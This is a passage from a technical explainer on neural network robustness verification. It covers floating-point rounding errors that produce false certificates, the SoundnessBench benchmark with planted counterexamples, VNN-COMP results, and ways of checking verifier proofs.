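Murray then changed the digit classifier as in the example with M, adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference, and test accuracy falls only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. For 24 of them, the attack found an image within that distance that the program put in a different class. Similar changes produced 204 false verdicts on a classifier of clothing images and 370 on a CIFAR-10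 classifier (7.9% of its certified images). The true numbers may be higher because the attack can miss counterexamples.

Rounding in the deployed program is therefore mainly a security problem for someone who verifies a network from an untrusted supplier. Accidental failures require conditions such as a very small margin or a number format with few digits.

### Testing verifiers on problems with known answers

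Competitions usually detect false proofs through the counterexamples that other tools submit. This doesn't work when a buggy tool reports a proof on a problem that no other tool solves.

A ROBUST verdict can be wrong, as happened in VNN-COMP 2023. The verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a benchmark with vision transformers, an image-recognition design that is hard to verify. No other tool had found a counterexample to any instance. *SoundnessBench* reports that Marabou's result later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how it used an external solver.

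The benchmark SoundnessBench avoids relying on other tools by using networks with known counterexamples. Its developers build each network in three steps:

1. For half of the reference inputs, choose a random point in the input region and a wrong class for it.
2. Train the network to give the wrong class at each chosen point, while also training it on attacked inputs so that it gives the right class elsewhere.
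3. Discard any planted point that did not become a counterexample, and any instance where a stronger attack finds a counterexample.

The two training goals conflict because attacks easily find a planted point where the wrong class wins by a large margin. The loss therefore stops rewarding further increases once the margin reaches a set limit. Training on new attacked inputs can also undo progress on earlier ones, so each step reuses attacks from several recent rounds. The other half of the reference inputs have no planted point, so developers can't assume that every property is false.

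The resulting collection has 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples. It revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. When VNN-COMP first used the benchmark in 2025, every instance had a counterexample, so any "unsat" answer probably meant a bug, according to Kaulen and colleagues. The 2026 version mixes true and false properties.

The table shows the 2026 results that Ladner and colleagues report for its 60 instances:

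| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| N2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |

SuperSimple's standard gradient attack found none of the 45 known counterexamples, so the hiding worked against at least that attack.

The organisers penalise a tool for a false proof and also for a missing or invalid counterexample. All eight of NeuralSAT's penalties are on instances where α,β-CROWN found a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT may have wrongly called those networks robust, or it may have given the right verdict without valid evidence. The published results do not show which happened.

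α,β-CROWN's penalty is on an instance that no other tool decided. An "unsat" answer there would normally have counted as correct, since nobody had a counterexample to refute it. The penalty therefore probably came from a faulty counterexample, and is not evidence of a false proof.

SAT ReLU, the benchmark that turns logic puzzles into networks, has known answers for all 100 of its instances, so false proofs and false counterexamples can be detected without comparing tools. CORA received one penalty and SuperSimple received 14, although SuperSimple's bounds are sound in theory. Again, the totals do not separate false proofs from faulty counterexamples.

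NeuralSAT scored perfectly on the SAT ReLU networks but received eight penalties on SoundnessBench. The SAT ReLU networks have a single hidden layer, so running NeuralSAT on them does not test its code for convolutions or deeper networks. A verifier can pass any such test and still have bugs that the test did not trigger.

### The vision-transformer result

The 2026 competition again included a vision-transformer benchmark, with 200 instances. The tool ACT reported proofs for all of them:

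| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 200 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 111 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 70 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 | 0 |
| N2v | 20 | 0 |

The benchmark's designers removed every instance where an attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample. They warn that the remaining instances may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. They also removed the instances that simple linear bounds could prove. Under the competition rules, a proof that nobody refutes counts as correct. ACT received the full 100 points for the benchmark, and α,β-CROWN received 61.5.

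α,β-CROWN, the next best tool, left at least 77 of ACT's proofs unconfirmed. These proofs may still be correct, because ACT may have a method that suits these networks. Its developers also describe a built-in check for unsound bounds, which runs the network on sample inputs and tests whether every neuron stays within its computed bounds. In the small network at ε = 1, for example, the input (1, 1) would expose a false claim that the first pre-activation never exceeds 1. But the check can miss a mistake that affects only inputs outside the sample.

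Other results give some reason for doubt. On CIFAR-100, ACT proved 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. On a benchmark of distorted digits with eight false properties, ACT found one valid counterexample and received penalties on the other seven. It did not enter SoundnessBench, the most direct test for false proofs. Neither these results nor the benchmark score can settle whether all 200 proofs are correct.

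### What it costs to account for rounding

A verifier can make its proofs cover the deployed program by allowing for the largest rounding error that program could make. Murray does this for the Lipschitz check by requiring the margin to exceed L × ε plus a rounding allowance that holds for every input in the region. If the allowance for the small network were 0.001, the largest certifiable radius would fall from 1.25 to 1.2495.

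The new check rejects all the false verdicts Murray found and takes only milliseconds per image. The allowance reduces certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements in double precision recover most of the loss. The method assumes standard rounding and an activation function that introduces no rounding of its own, which rules out sigmoid and tanh but not ReLU.

Other ways of allowing for rounding can lose many more certificates. Murray compared the method with GPUPoly, a GPU verifier that also accounts for floating-point errors. In single precision, GPUPoly certified almost nothing on four of the five image models because its rounding allowances were too large. Even with smaller allowances that understate the possible rounding error, it lost most of its certificates on three of the models.

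Another option is to fix exactly how the deployed program computes. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is practically sound for a sum if the verifier follows the same order, precision and rounding rules as the program. The robustness proof then applies only to that setup, so a different GPU or batch size may require a new proof. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which spaces all numbers evenly and makes rounding errors easier to limit.

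### Verifying the program itself

Verifiers for ordinary software can analyse the code that runs the network, including its rounding. Most neural network verifiers instead read files in the ONNX format, which does not record enough detail about how a program will do the arithmetic to determine its rounding.

Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give an example of a mathematical property that fails in floating-point arithmetic. The activation function SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases. In single precision, however, it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286, so the computed value does decrease. A proof that assumed SoftSign never decreases would be wrong for the program, although only by a tiny amount.

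Eight software verifiers were tested on 912 C programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict on 11% of the programs, an incorrect one on 3%, and no verdict on the rest. About one in five definite verdicts was therefore wrong. The tools also had trouble with more than one layer at a time. Giving them the code for mathematical functions such as tanh hardly helped.

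Software verifiers check the program that will actually run, but they are still less dependable than the neural network verifiers they would replace. They also have to make assumptions about the program's math library, whose results can differ between systems.

### Why a proof is harder to check than a counterexample

Checking a counterexample takes one run of the network, but a robustness proof has to account for every input in the region. To check such a proof, a separate program needs a record of how the verifier divided the region and why each part is safe.

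The branch-and-bound tree provides such a record. The checker has to confirm that the final subproblems cover the whole region and that each has a valid, positive lower bound. It can do this without repeating the search for the splits or the best multipliers.

In the earlier β-CROWN example, the verifier may need many gradient steps to find that β = 1 is the best multiplier. The checker only has to compute the bound once, at β = 1, and confirm that it is positive.

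Checking is difficult because there are so many subproblems. In the β-CROWN runs that averaged 208,000 subproblems, about half, or 104,000, would be final subproblems that need checking. Each check involves bounds on many neurons, and the checker has to use exact arithmetic or careful rounding.

A better proof format may not always avoid this. If every robust network had a proof that was quick to check, so would the networks built from unsolvable logic puzzles. Every unsolvable puzzle would then have a short proof that it has no solution, which most computer scientists believe is false. A solvable puzzle always has a short proof, because its solution is one.

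Isac and colleagues published a verifier that produces such proofs in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, whose group also works on NeuralSAT, continued this work in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*. *SoundnessBench* notes that proof-producing verifiers depend on one underlying verifier, so they cannot test the soundness of most other tools.

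Checking a proof can catch bugs and rounding errors in the verifier, but only if the checker is correct. The checker is usually simpler than the verifier, so its developers may be able to prove it correct with a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step. People still have to trust any part of the software that the proof does not cover. Murray, for example, checked the theory of the new method in Rocq, a proof assistant, but the experiments used a separate Python certifier that has no such proof.

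A checked proof about exact arithmetic also doesn't cover rounding in the deployed program unless it includes an allowance for that rounding, as Murray's method does.

Ladner and colleagues list proofs for "unsat" answers as a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP. If the 2026 competition had required such proofs, the organisers could have checked ACT's 200 vision-transformer results without waiting for another tool to confirm or refute them.
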